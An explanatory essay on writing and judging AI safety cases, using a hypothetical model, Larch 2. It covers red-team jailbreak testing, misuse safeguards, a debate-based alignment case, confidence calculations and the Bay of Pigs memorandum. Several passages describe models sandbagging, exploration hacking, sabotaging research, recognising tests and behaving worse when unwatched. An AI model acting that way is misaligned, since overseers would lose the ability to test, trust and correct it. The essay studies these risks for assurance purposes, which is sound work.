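For conventional attacks, the writer then lists risk models, each of which combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, a "technical non-expert" uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure, such as a power grid. The claim is that the model cannot raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice" or above. Developers need to test only the easiest risk models, on the assumption that an AI model too weak to help with a simple attack is also too weak to help with a hard one. Goemans and colleagues warn that the list may be incomplete because governments keep some attack methods secret, and they suggest asking national cybersecurity authorities for help. The assumption about easy attacks is also doubtful because language models have uneven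 abilities. A model that is bad at persuading an employee to reveal a password might be very good at reading source code.

Testers cannot let the model attack a real power grid, so the writer replaces the risk model with proxy tasks. The template uses two sets of capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden string of characters. One set tests finding flaws and the other tests exploiting them. These exercises are easy to mark, but failing them must be good evidence that the model could not help with the real attack. To set the pass mark, the developer needs to know how non-experts and apprentices score without the model, ideally from an experiment with both groups. However, volunteers may be less determined than criminals and have different resources. A developer under pressure to release might also choose tasks that its model happens to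 fail, so Goemans and colleagues want outsiders to check the selection.

Next the testers choose whether to have the model do the tasks alone, give it occasional hints, or have people use it as an assistant and measure how much better they do. Each method can miss something that another would catch. An experiment with beginners shows whether the model teaches them anything useful, but a skilled attacker could build the model into an automated agent that does better than any beginner with a chat window.

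Finally, even if Larch 2 scores below the apprentice level on both sets, the writer still has to show that the testers got the model's best performance. The testers might have used poor prompts and tools. To rule this out, Goemans and colleagues would have them keep improving the prompts, the software around the model and its training on similar tasks until further effort brings little gain. Even then, a foreign intelligence service might do better by training the model on a private collection of software flaws. The model might also have sandbagged, meaning that it deliberately performed badly. Training it on correct solutions should expose this, because it would then have to reveal its ability or fail to learn, but the training may not work if the examples are poorly suited to the model.

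Goemans and colleagues often recommend a cautious pass mark to protect against these failures. For example, if apprentices solve 40% of the tasks, the developer might set the limit at 20%. This margin absorbs moderate errors in testing, but it does not help if the tasks measure the wrong skill, and it leaves less room for the model to improve before the argument fails. In the template, each claim is also simply true or false. A reviewer who was 90% confident in each of six independent steps would be only about 53% confident that all of them held, which is far too low for a claim about one chance in ten million.

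When the template appeared in 2024, developers relied largely on inability arguments, whether or not they wrote them down. The most capable models are now too good at cybersecurity for those arguments to hold there. The Critical threshold, which OpenAI applied to Astra in September 2026, is far above the apprentice level in the template's example. No choice of practice exercises could support a general inability claim for such a model. Developers of weaker models can still use the argument, as can frontier developers in fields where their models still perform poorly.

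Larch 2 solves more of the exercises than apprentices do, so its developer has to abandon the inability argument for cyberattacks. Tests have already ruled out the same argument for biological weapons.

### A safeguards argument for misuse

Clymer and colleagues describe a safeguards argument from start to finish. Their hypothetical developer has a model that would give attackers real help if it answered every request. The attackers are novices, meaning people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. An attempt counts if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

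The developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and runs one filter on each request and another on each answer. It checks users' identities, so that someone who loses an account cannot easily open another, and reports the worst cases to the police. It also pays people who report jailbreaks and buys black-market jailbreaks that novices could afford. Every 24 hours it retrains the model and the filters on any newly discovered jailbreaks.

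To find out how well this works, experts write a representative set of harmful requests, and a paid red team tries to get them answered. The developer grades each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for an answer as useful as the unprotected model's. The results are plotted as a curve for each red-teamer, showing how many requests they had fulfilled after a given amount of effort. Constantly banning red-teamers would interrupt their search for jailbreaks, so the developer instead tells them when they would have lost an account and adds time to their score. A second red team works out how much time to add by trying to get past the identity checks.

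These curves show how much work the safeguards create, and the next step is to estimate how many attacks that work prevents. Clymer and colleagues use what they call an uplift model:

```
Risk                = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt
Added risk          = risk with the protected model − risk with no model
Effect of safeguards: p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

a      attempts expected per year
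D      expected damage from a successful attempt
f(t)   how the time that attackers are willing to spend is distributed
p(t)   chance of success after time t
r      number of harmful requests answered
Q      requests per day that a novice would make to the unprotected model
E(r)   time spent evading safeguards to get r requests answered
```

The last equation uses the red team's results. Suppose a novice would send 10 requests a day to an unprotected Larch 2. After 20 days and 200 answers, the novice has some chance of success. If the red team's results imply that getting 200 answers past the safeguards takes an extra 60 days, the novice reaches the same chance only after 80 days. Most people willing to spend three weeks on a project will have given up by then. The integral adds up this effect over everyone who might try.

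For the Larch 2 claim, D becomes the chance that a successful attack kills 1,000 or more people. Suppose experts expect five attempts a year and cautiously assume that every success would kill that many. To stay within the 4 in 100 million allowed for biology, Larch 2 could then add no more than 8 in a billion to the average attempt's chance of success. A red team can measure the delay that safeguards cause but not a probability that small, so the result would depend heavily on the experts' estimates of how many people try, how long they persist and how often they succeed. Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They choose pessimistic values in response, but warn that too much pessimism would cause false alarms and burden companies for no reason.

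Safeguards can also fail after release, when many more people are looking for jailbreaks. The hypothetical developer therefore keeps its red team working throughout the deployment and promises to correct any dangerous trend within a month, by restricting access if necessary. Clymer and colleagues test this promise with a simulation in which a universal jailbreak, one that works on any request, suddenly defeats all the safeguards. In their example, the risk takes three months to exceed the threshold because attackers still need time to carry out an attack, so a response within one month is fast enough. They assume that the jailbreak does not lead more people to attempt an attack, which may be too optimistic because news of it could attract people who would otherwise never have tried.

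The written case groups these pieces under three claims. The first is that helping novices along the chosen route is the only way the model could push the risk above the threshold. The second is that the risk stays below the threshold as long as the developer keeps the safeguards in place and follows its policies. The third is that the developer will keep the safeguards in place.

Most of the detailed evidence concerns the second claim. The developer has to show, for instance, that its red-teamers are on average more skilled than novices, have comparable resources and get large payments for success. The red-teamers must not own shares in the company, because that would give them a reason to fail. The developer also has to argue that the model behaves in the tests as it will after release. Clymer and colleagues think this assumption is reasonable, partly because a model's misaligned goals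 would be unlikely to include helping novices build weapons.

The first claim gets much less support, although the whole case depends on it. The only evidence listed is experts' assessment of the model's test results. For Larch 2, those experts would have to conclude that trained biologists, terrorist groups with money and governments would all gain too little from the model to matter. That is a bold conclusion, because a skilled user may know exactly which two or three questions are worth asking. A reviewer should probably spend more time on this claim than on the design of the red-team exercise.

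Biology suits this argument fairly well because making a weapon takes a novice many requests over weeks or months. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the case is hard to make where a few requests can do great damage, or where the harm follows within days. Some cyberattacks fit that description. There are also so many ways to attack a computer system that no set of test requests is likely to represent them all. The developer could test requests that resemble legitimate security work, reasoning that if users cannot get those answered, they will not get help with openly malicious ones. But a public model that refused everything resembling security work would be useless to the people who repair software. The developer of Larch 2 would therefore find its claim about cyberattacks harder to support than its claim about biology, which makes a restricted release to security firms more attractive.

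### An argument from the model's dispositions

While the safeguards argument is about users, a case based on trust has to show that the model itself would not choose to cause harm. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines such a case for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by falsifying results. The agent's work may be too advanced for people to judge directly, so they cannot simply reward good answers and penalise bad ones.

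The proposed solution trains the agent by having two AI systems debate. One gives an answer and breaks its reasoning into smaller claims, and the other estimates how likely each claim is to be true. They then keep breaking down a disputed claim until it is simple enough for a human judge, or a model simulating one, to settle. If the rules are right, honesty is the best strategy for both systems.

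The safety case then rests on four claims:

- Training has brought both systems close to an equilibrium, in which neither could do better by changing its strategy.
- At that equilibrium, the agent gives wrong answers in no more than a small, known fraction of cases.
- The fraction stays small after deployment, because the developer continues to judge the agent's work by debate and retrain it.
- The agent cannot do unacceptable harm with so few errors.

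Debate has to substitute for having judges consider every possible argument and counterargument, which nobody could do in practice. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues compare this to Go, where a single game between two strong players follows only one sequence of moves but is evidence of who would win if someone could examine every possible sequence.

The fourth claim depends on where the agent works. In the sketch, it runs for perhaps 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection, sends back a research paper, and loses everything else when the developer resets the system. If it takes 1,000 actions in that time and at most one in 1,000 is bad, the expected number of bad actions is about one, which is too few if convincing sabotage requires 20. The argument fails if the agent can coordinate with later runs or find a single action that does the damage.

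Buhl, Pfau and colleagues conclude that the argument "is not strong with current techniques". The largest gap concerns exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies during training so that training never reinforces them. The case needs evidence that the model has not done this, and nobody knows how to get it. The case also needs ordinary training methods to reach the equilibrium in a realistic amount of time, and nobody has shown that they would.

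The judges are another weakness. Random mistakes should average out over many debates, but the model would learn to exploit a bias that most people share. A dishonest debater might also win with an argument whose flaw neither side had enough computing power to find. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues hope that a new form of debate will make this a losing strategy, but it works only where small changes in the estimated probabilities do not alter the final answer. Where they do, the system gives no answer, which is safe but not very useful if it happens often. In experiments, debate has made judges more accurate when the debaters had information that the judges lacked, but this result has not carried over to debates where judges and debaters knew about the same amount.

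Even if completed, the sketch would not suit Larch 2. It covers technical research questions in an isolated data centre, whereas the public will ask Larch 2 about anything and may act on a single answer. To address the risk from the model's own actions, the developer would have to argue that containment and monitoring would prevent Larch 2 from doing much harm even if it tried.

### The York critique

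These examples all come from AI researchers, and specialists in older industries have criticised them. In March 2026, Feakins and colleagues at the University of York argued that AI safety cases use the method's name and prestige but leave out much of its practice. AI developers cannot cite the method's success in aviation or nuclear power as a reason to use it if they leave out the techniques those industries use.

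Feakins and colleagues mainly object that developers write safety cases too late. Developers build a model, test it and then argue from the results that it is safe to release. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aircraft engines, which are safe because engineers made careful choices throughout the design. Testing is only one step, and nobody would accept an engine just because the planes had not crashed in trials. For an AI model, the earlier choices include what to leave out of the training data and whether to build a model whose reasoning people cannot read. They also object to separate cases for separate stages, such as initial training, because decisions at one stage affect the risks at the next. They would presumably also object to OpenAI's plan for safety cases that cover only reinforcement learning.

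Feakins and colleagues also think the cases cover too few hazards. Most concentrate on catastrophes such as biological weapons or a model that deceives its developers, but a model that flatters its users can do psychological harm long before anything catastrophic happens. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only when it could cost billions of dollars, and who gets to decide what counts as a hazard.

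The third complaint is that AI developers neglect the routine work that continues for as long as a system is in use. In other industries, engineers keep a hazard log, which records each known danger and what has been done about it. They try to eliminate each hazard, or reduce it if they can't, and a named person decides whether to accept the remaining risk. Feakins and colleagues also found structural errors. In the cyber template, for instance, the claim about novel attacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why monitoring and an emergency plan would be enough. They add that none of the AI safety cases they cite had undergone formal peer review.

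Goemans and colleagues offer their template as one component of a safety case because, they say, a complete case covering every risk throughout a model's life does not yet seem feasible. Buhl and colleagues concentrate on catastrophic risks because the companies' safety frameworks do. They agree with York about timing, and recommend that developers sketch the argument during development, use it to choose safeguards, and update it after release. For example, if a case relies on a model refusing 99% of harmful requests, the developer should keep checking the actual refusal rate.

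The complaint about lateness applies to the cyber template, where almost all the evidence comes from testing a finished model. It applies less to the debate sketch, whose central evidence is about how the developer trains the agent. Clymer and colleagues also provide for continuous testing and repair after release, although they take the model itself as given. The complaint about hazards is partly a disagreement about purpose. A developer can reasonably write a case about mass deaths alone, as long as nobody presents it as showing that the model is safe in general.

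Feakins and colleagues give their own example, covering deceptive models and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and list controls for each hazard during development, at deployment and afterwards. In a simpler illustration for weapons, they start with the dangerous material in the training data, which a developer cannot remove completely. They then add training on human feedback and further training to deal with the harmful answers that remain. This gives a fuller record of what the developer did, but does not show that the remaining risk is small enough. They cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that reduced scheming from over 10% to under 1%, and suggest that a developer might accept the remainder as residual risk. Under a threshold of 1 in 10 million, the writer would still have to explain what the model could do in the remaining cases.

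A history of careful development is no substitute for an argument about the outcome, but it can supply evidence that tests of the finished model cannot. If the developer of Larch 2 had removed detailed material on dangerous viruses before training, a low score on virology questions would be more convincing, because the missing material, and not only poor prompting, could explain it. To use that evidence, the developer would have to start the hazard log before training and record what it removed.

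## Weighing the evidence and stating confidence

Suppose red-teamers try 300 jailbreaks on Larch 2 and none of them works. This does not show that jailbreaks never work, but it limits how often they can. If each attempt has a chance p of succeeding and the attempts are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians set this equal to 0.05 to find the 95% upper bound, which is the highest success rate that the record leaves reasonably open:

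```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05,  so  p ≈ 3/n

n = 300           p ≈ 1%
n = 30,000,000    p ≈ 1 in 10 million
```

One success in the 300 attempts would raise the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

The top-level claim for Larch 2 is that the risk of a catastrophe is 1 in 10 million per year. To support this claim by this method alone, the developer would have to observe 30 million years of public use without a catastrophe. The developer can only test parts of the claim, such as how often the safeguards fail, and argue from those parts to the whole.

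Aviation has the same problem. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, calculate that testing an aircraft system to the required rate of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours would take around 115,000 years. Regulators can approve aircraft anyway because engineers have good reason, before testing begins, to think that the software has few or no critical faults. If they are 95% confident of this, a period of testing without failures justifies expecting no failures for a further period ten times as long. Regulators also don't need assurance for the fleet's whole life at the start, because they can approve a few aircraft for a few months and then use the experience from those flights.

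Aircraft engineers' initial confidence comes from a nearly complete understanding of how the aircraft works. Nobody understands a large language model that well, so an AI developer has to rely more heavily on tests than an aircraft manufacturer does.

The attempts are also rarely independent. If the 300 jailbreak attempts use 30 techniques, each on ten requests, a technique that fails on one request will probably fail on the others too. The developer has learned little more than it would from 30 attempts, and the bound is closer to 10% than 1%.

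Test attempts to get past the safeguards are also not a random sample of what users will do. If one prompt in 10,000 gets through, an ordinary user will almost never come across it. Unless the developer bans the account first, an attacker who automates the search may well find it within a few tens of thousands of attempts and can then share it with others.

### How doubt accumulates

As with the steps of the cyber template, confidence falls when a case needs several claims to be true at once. If a reviewer is 95% confident of each of five independent claims, the chance that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. The claims may not be independent, because one bad assumption about attackers could undermine several of them. Even if they aren't, the chance that at least one claim is false is at most the sum of the five 5% doubts, or 25%, so the chance that all five are true is at least 75%.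 Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, call this conservative calculation the sum of doubts.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) tries both calculations on part of the cyber template by Goemans and colleagues. The claim is that a developer could detect a new kind of cyberattack and take its model offline within seven days, allowing one day to notice the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to withdraw the model. With the conditions attached to each step, the claim rests on seven elements, which the paper gives illustrative confidences of between 60% and 90%. Multiplying them gives an overall confidence of 17%, and the sum of doubts gives zero. Reaching 95% overall would require about 99.3% confidence in every element, and these seven elements are only a small part of one argument.

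Both calculations also penalise thorough writers. The calculated confidence falls when a writer spells out a hidden assumption, because that adds another doubt, and rises when a writer deletes a claim. An approver who compared two cases by these totals might therefore choose the one that left more out.

### When the argument itself is wrong

A very small estimate of risk is only as good as the argument behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express this with a formula in which X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound:

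```
P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)
```

The safety case provides only P(X|A), the risk if its own reasoning is right. Suppose the case for Larch 2 puts this at 1 in 10 million. The reviewers think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is wrong, and that the risk would then be 1 in 1,000:

```
P(X) = (1/10,000,000 × 0.999) + (1/1,000 × 1/1,000)
     ≈ 1.1 in a million
```

The total is eleven times the figure in the case. Almost all of it comes from the possibility that the case's argument is mistaken, so halving that figure would barely change the total. The physicists who calculated before the 1945 Trinity test that an atomic bomb would not ignite the atmosphere also depended on their argument being correct.

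A 1 in 1,000 chance of error is an optimistic assumption. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so serious errors must be more common than retractions. If the chance of error were 1 in 100, the risk from Larch 2 would be about 100 times the figure in the safety case.

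Ord and colleagues divide possible mistakes into those in the theory, the model and the calculation. For Larch 2, the theory includes the assumption that only novices gain enough from using it to matter. The model is the equation that converts red-teamers' delays into prevented attacks. The calculation could contain a spreadsheet error. Checking the arithmetic would not reveal that a trained biologist had found Larch 2 useful.

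Uncertainty about a moderate risk estimate could just as well mean that the true risk is lower, but when the claimed risk is 1 in 10 million, almost any other plausible value is higher. No argument can be free of error, but Ord and colleagues answer that this does not make the exercise hopeless, because a second, independent argument can reduce the problem greatly. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong and their errors are unrelated, the chance that both are wrong is 1 in a million. For Larch 2, an argument from safeguards and an argument that the training data lacked the dangerous material might be close to independent, while two analyses that use the same experts' guesses about terrorists would not be.

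### Assurance 2.0

Assurance 2.0 is a method, developed by Bloomfield and Rushby, for deciding whether a safety case justifies confidence. Reviewers check the logic and search for defeaters before they consider probabilities. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), the manifesto that introduced the method, allows the required level of confidence to vary between systems. Aviation and industrial standards likewise require more evidence where a failure would do more harm.

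Hawkins accepts that most arguments in a safety case are inductive, but Assurance 2.0 requires that the larger claim must be true if the smaller claims are. Where the smaller claims only suggest the larger one, Bloomfield and Rushby think the gap may hide a safety flaw. The writer must close it with a "sideclaim", which states the condition under which the larger claim follows. Where the Larch 2 case divides the total risk among separate dangers, the sideclaim is that the reserve is large enough to cover all unlisted dangers. Stating this explicitly lets reviewers challenge an assumption they might have missed in an ordinary argument.

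The method also separates what a test measured from what the developer wants to conclude. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate this with a survey of American bombers in the Second World War. The survey covered only aircraft that returned, and these had the fewest bullet holes per square foot in their engines because most aircraft hit there had not come back. It would have been a mistake to conclude that the engines needed armour least. An AI developer would make the same mistake if it judged its misuse filters by the misuse they had caught.

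An unresolved defeater leaves a claim, and every claim that depends on it, unsupported. The developer has to refute the defeater, change the system or the argument, or explicitly accept it as a residual doubt too small to matter. The case is finished when its reviewers are confident that no credible new information would change the decision. This standard is hard to meet for a frontier model because new jailbreaks and new uses appear all the time. The developer could meet it more easily for a decision that covers three months than for one that covers a year.

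### Where numbers mislead

Bloomfield and Rushby originally offered multiplication and the sum of doubts for calculating confidence. By 2025 they no longer recommended either for general use, because both take little account of how an argument works. Bloomfield and Rushby now choose the formula according to why the smaller claims support the larger one. In their example, three claims have confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%:

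| How the claims support the conclusion | Calculation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All are needed, and may depend on each other | Add the doubts | At least 55% |
| All are needed, and are independent | Multiply the confidences | 61% |
| Each covers an equal, separate part of the risk | Take the average | 85% |
| All answer the same doubts | Take the highest | 90% |
| Each answers doubts independently of the others | Multiply the doubts | 99.7% |

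The new formulas are more sensible, but they give the writer a lot of freedom. For example, a writer can raise the stated confidence from 90% to 99.7% just by deciding that three tests are independent.

Averaging is also risky when the dangers differ. It measures how much of the total concern the developer has addressed, so good evidence about cyberattacks can offset poor evidence about biological weapons. The Larch 2 case sets a separate limit for each danger, and all of them must hold.

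Even the recommended formula for independent evidence can give odd results. In another example, testing gives 95% confidence and a separate analysis gives 90%, which combine to 99.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply this by 90%, their confidence that the two methods are diverse enough, and get 89.5%, which is less than testing gave alone. If the methods overlapped completely, their own rule for overlapping evidence would still give 95%.

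Graydon and Holloway tested 12 methods for quantifying confidence in safety arguments by altering their inventors' examples, and found that all of them could give implausible results. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that their newer method avoids those failures, but they value it mainly for comparing arguments and finding weak points.

To make the initial probabilities more reproducible, Barrett and colleagues used a version of the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates and revise them after seeing one another's reasoning, but with language models in place of the experts. They used it to estimate how likely eight defeaters of the cyber template were to be sustained. Seven of the estimates were between 62% and 73%, including the one for the worry that developers have an incentive not to shut a model down. The estimate for the possibility that a model would scheme to defeat the testers'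 extra training was 19%. Ten repetitions gave similar answers, but this shows only that the procedure is consistent, since language models trained on much the same text could agree and all be wrong.

Barrett and colleagues also propose a score for deciding which defeaters to investigate first. It adds the chance that a defeater is real to its effect on overall confidence, then divides the sum by the effort needed to resolve it. Because the score adds the first two numbers, a near-certain but trivial defeater can rank above an unlikely one that would ruin the case. Multiplying them would be better. They partly avoid the problem by having developers deal first with any defeater that threatens the logic of the argument.

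### Words and grades

Practitioners mostly distrust numerical confidence. In a study cited by Barrett and colleagues, 13 of the 19 practitioners interviewed had a negative view of it and one had a positive view. But words can mislead as well as numbers. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that officials understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways before the Bay of Pigs invasion. Before the Challenger disaster, managers relied on numerical estimates of risk even though engineers had serious doubts about the seals in cold weather.

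One compromise is to define each word as a probability. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a scale on which "very confident" means 99%, "confident" 90% and "neutral" 50%. Such a scale prevents the misunderstanding over "fair chance". It also shows how little assurance "very confident" gives for Larch 2, since it leaves a 1 in 100 chance of being wrong.

Another option is to count the defeaters that reviewers have resolved, as *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes. A case with 18 of 20 resolved gets the grade 18|20. The grade shows that somebody looked for problems, but the two unresolved defeaters may be the only ones that matter. A team could also improve its grade by listing many defeaters that are easy to resolve.

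Grading the remaining doubts is more useful. In Assurance 2.0, a significant doubt is above the threshold for concern on its own, so the developer has to remove or reduce it. A minor doubt is below the threshold, but many together might exceed it. Bloomfield and Rushby say that ten might be acceptable but a hundred might not. Minor doubts are manageable when their number and combined severity stay below the threshold. Negligible doubts don't matter even in large numbers.

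Barrett and colleagues recommend reporting the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, the degree of scientific agreement and any numerical confidence separately. This prevents a single score from hiding a weak argument behind a large number of tests. For Larch 2, the statement on biological weapons might read:

> Red-teamers made 300 attempts with 30 techniques and got no harmful answers. We are confident that the safeguards would delay novices by several weeks. We have no good evidence about how much trained biologists would gain from the model, and this uncertainty is significant.

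The numbers here come from counts, the defined word "confident" expresses a judgement, and the last two sentences show where the case is weakest. The approvers would have learned much less from a single figure of 88%.

### Why evidence from AI tests is weak

A test strongly supports a claim only if the result would probably have been different had the claim been false. Suppose the developer wants to show that Larch 2 cannot disable the software that monitors it, and the reviewers start out 50% confident that this is true. A model without this ability would score low on the test 95% of the time. If the testers are so good that a model with the ability would score low only 5% of the time, a low score raises the reviewers' confidence to 95%. If the testers are rushed, and a model with the ability would score low half the time, a low score raises their confidence only to 66%.

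Assurance 2.0 includes formal measures of this kind, but external reviewers who tried them on a Google DeepMind safety case found the outputs "not directly useful" (*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, 2026). The comparison behind these measures still helps show what goes wrong with tests of AI models.

Testers often fail to draw out a model's full ability because they lack time. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological abilities, agreed to five business days with OpenAI's Astra before its public release in 2026 but got four, and had to reduce the scope of its assessment. According to a standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. A low score after four days is weak evidence of what attackers could get from a model,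 because they will have months.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, warned in an open statement that models are becoming so aware of their situation that researchers are losing the ability to test how they behave when they think nobody is watching. Such a difference in behaviour would undermine the safeguards argument for Larch 2, which assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests and after release. If Larch 2 refuses more often when a request looks like red-teaming, the developer will overestimate how long the safeguards delay a real attacker.

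Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that there is fairly strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks to pursue long-term goals. That makes deliberate, long-range deception less likely, but a model without any such goal could still learn to behave better in tests because training rewarded it for doing well on them. Mallen also said that it is very difficult to know whether results apply outside the test setting.

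Models are likely to get better at recognizing tests because the ability this requires is commercially useful. The DeepMind safety case relied partly on the argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not understand its own situation well enough to cause severe harm. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* objects that developers are trying to build such abilities into their products. Evidence that a model lacks them may therefore not apply to the next version.

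A benchmark is saturated when models solve nearly all of it. A perfect score on a set of hacking exercises shows that Larch 2 can solve the hardest one, but not how much harder an exercise it could solve. The developer then has no baseline for its forecast of a year's improvement, and a later version could become far more dangerous with no change in its score. Saturation isn't a problem in a test of refusals, where a perfect score is the aim, but the developer has to keep finding new attacks to test.

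Testers can sometimes detect these problems by reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. This reasoning may include remarks that a task looks artificial, or discussion of whether to fail on purpose. Testers lose this check if the reasoning becomes terse or private, or if the model does more of its work without writing it out. The absence of suspicious remarks is reassuring only if the model would have written out any such reasoning. Training a model not to make these remarks may remove the evidence without changing the behaviour.

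More tests of the same kind add little. Bloomfield and Rushby show that new evidence adds most when it would have been surprising given the evidence already collected. After 300 refusals, one more is expected. Reviewers would learn more from a record of what the developer removed from the training data, an experiment with human novices, or logs from real use, since each could fail for a different reason.

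### A decision rule for Larch 2

The formula by Ord and colleagues can help a developer decide how to respond to a gap in the case. The developer can gather more evidence to reduce the chance that the argument is wrong, or it can limit the release to fewer people, whose identities it knows, to reduce the harm if the argument is wrong. If neither would help enough, the developer should not release the model.

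The reviewers should ask for more evidence when a test could settle the doubt before release and its result might change the decision. Release waits until the result is in. They should recommend a narrower release when no practical test would settle the doubt but a smaller scope would take the doubtful claim out of the case. They should recommend refusal when every version of the release depends on the doubtful claim and its failure could lead to mass deaths. For Larch 2, this gives:

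| Gap | Response |
|---|---|
| The 300 jailbreak attempts used only 30 techniques | More evidence: a new red team with new techniques |
| Biology testers had four days | More evidence: at least 20 business days |
| Nobody knows how much trained biologists gain | More evidence from an experiment; if that is impractical, access only for vetted users outside biology |
| Test requests cannot represent all cyberattacks | Narrower release: full model for vetted security firms, restricted version for the public |
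| Larch 2 behaves worse when it thinks nobody is watching | Refusal until the developer can explain and correct it |
| The developer cannot withdraw the model before an attacker could finish | Refusal |

If Larch 2 behaves unsafely when it detects no monitoring, its release should be refused, because that behaviour casts doubt on almost every other test result, including those that would support a narrower release. It is less serious if the model only shows signs of recognising some tests. The developer could then run more realistic tests and interpret its existing results pessimistically.

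Filling the gaps in the table would still not establish the top-level claim. The risk limit for biology is 4 in 100 million per year. Suppose the case estimates the risk at half of that, and the reviewers allow a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is wrong. To stay within the limit, the annual risk if the argument is wrong would have to be below 1 in 50,000, and it is hard to see what evidence could support that figure for a model open to the public. The reviewers should therefore advise against public release under this threshold.

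The developer might reply that no frontier model could meet the threshold, which is probably true. It could then propose a looser one, but it should do so openly, in a new case that explains why the higher risk is acceptable. It should not keep the original threshold and raise its stated confidence to meet it.

Meanwhile, the developer could write a separate safety case for a three-month release to vetted security firms, with biology requests blocked. Experience from that release could support a somewhat wider one. But vetted firms have little reason to attack the safeguards, so three months without incident would be weak evidence that the safeguards would withstand attacks from the public.

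## Presenting the case to approvers without losing information

The full safety case for Larch 2 might run to hundreds of pages, and the executives who decide on its release will probably read only a few of them. The safety-case team condenses the testers' reports, the reviewers condense the case, and a senior manager turns the review into a briefing. Even if everyone does honest and competent work, the briefing may make the model sound safer than the testers found it to be.

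### How doubts disappear

Suppose the testers have 12 open doubts about Larch 2, and each of the three summaries keeps 60% of the doubts in the version before it:

```
12 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 2.6
```

Fewer than three of the testers' 12 doubts reach the approvers. Each summary would have to keep about 97% of the doubts for 11 to reach them. The approvers cannot notice the loss, because a briefing with three doubts looks the same whether the testers had three or 12. The loss also makes the case look stronger, because a reader who adds up the doubts finds fewer of them.

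The 60% figure is invented, and real losses are not random. Good summarisers drop the trivial doubts first, but they may also drop a doubt because it takes half a page to explain or falls outside their specialty. The worst doubts about a frontier model are often of this kind.

Caveats are especially easy to lose because a sentence usually reads better without them. Suppose the testers write that red-teamers made 300 jailbreak attempts with 30 techniques and none succeeded. This is shortened to "none of 300 jailbreaks worked", and then to "resistance to jailbreaks is strong". Each version is a fair summary of the one before, but the first change drops the number of techniques, which is the reason to think that the true success rate could be nearer 10% than 1%. The second drops the number of attempts, so the approvers can't work out an upper limit on the success rate.

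Disagreement can disappear in a similar way. If one biologist on the review team thinks that trained biologists would gain a lot from Larch 2 and four colleagues disagree, the team may discuss it and record only the majority view. The approvers then read that "the reviewers concluded" something, without learning that one of them still objects. Reviewers have to settle most disputes themselves, or the approvers would have too many to consider, but they should report a dispute to the approvers when the losing side's view, if correct, would change the decision.

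### The "fair chance" of 1961

When John F. Kennedy became president in January 1961, he inherited a CIA plan to land Cuban exiles in Cuba and overthrow Fidel Castro. He asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, to review it, and a committee under Brigadier General David Gray did the work. According to *Kennedy and the Bay of Pigs* (Bates and Rosenbloom, 1998), the CIA's lack of organisation shocked the committee, which gave the Chiefs a somewhat pessimistic evaluation. The Chiefs toned it down and reported that the plan had "a fair chance of ultimate success". Gray later explained that his committee had expected readers to take "a fair chance" to mean "not too good".

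Kennedy's officials understood it differently. The Chiefs saw the operation as the CIA's and thought it improper to volunteer opinions, but the new administration didn't know this and took their lack of criticism for support. Kennedy let the preparations continue. The exiles landed in April, and within three days Castro's forces had defeated them and captured most of the roughly 1,400 men.

Some accounts of the episode put the odds behind the phrase at about 30%. Hamilton College's *Confronting the Fog of War*, a report of a lecture by the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman, attributes the figure to the Chiefs and adds that they did not want to express it as a number. Their memorandum contains no odds, so if somebody did estimate 30%, the number was lost before the memorandum reached its first reader.

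The memorandum itself is better evidence of how the warnings weakened. It appears as *Memorandum From the Joint Chiefs of Staff to Secretary of Defense McNamara* in Foreign Relations of the United States, together with the detailed annexes behind it. The conclusions at the front are milder than the annexes in at least three places:

| In the annexes | In the conclusions |
|---|---|
| The landing troops have had no amphibious training, and nobody has scheduled any | The amphibious assault should succeed even against light opposition, though personnel and plans for supplies are "marginal at best" |
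| The force is too small, and has the wrong mix of people, to run the port and control prisoners and civilians | "Additional planning is required" on local facilities and people |
| There is a "fair chance" of achieving one objective, which is to hold a beachhead long enough to set up a government and inspire uprisings | The whole plan has a "fair chance of ultimate success" |

The last change matters most. Overthrowing Castro required the uprisings to begin and then to succeed, so the Chiefs were using the same words for a less likely event. They kept serious warnings that their view of the exiles' fighting ability rested on second- and third-hand reports, and that supplies would be inadequate against moderate, determined resistance. But people remembered the "fair chance", which was the last of 17 conclusions.

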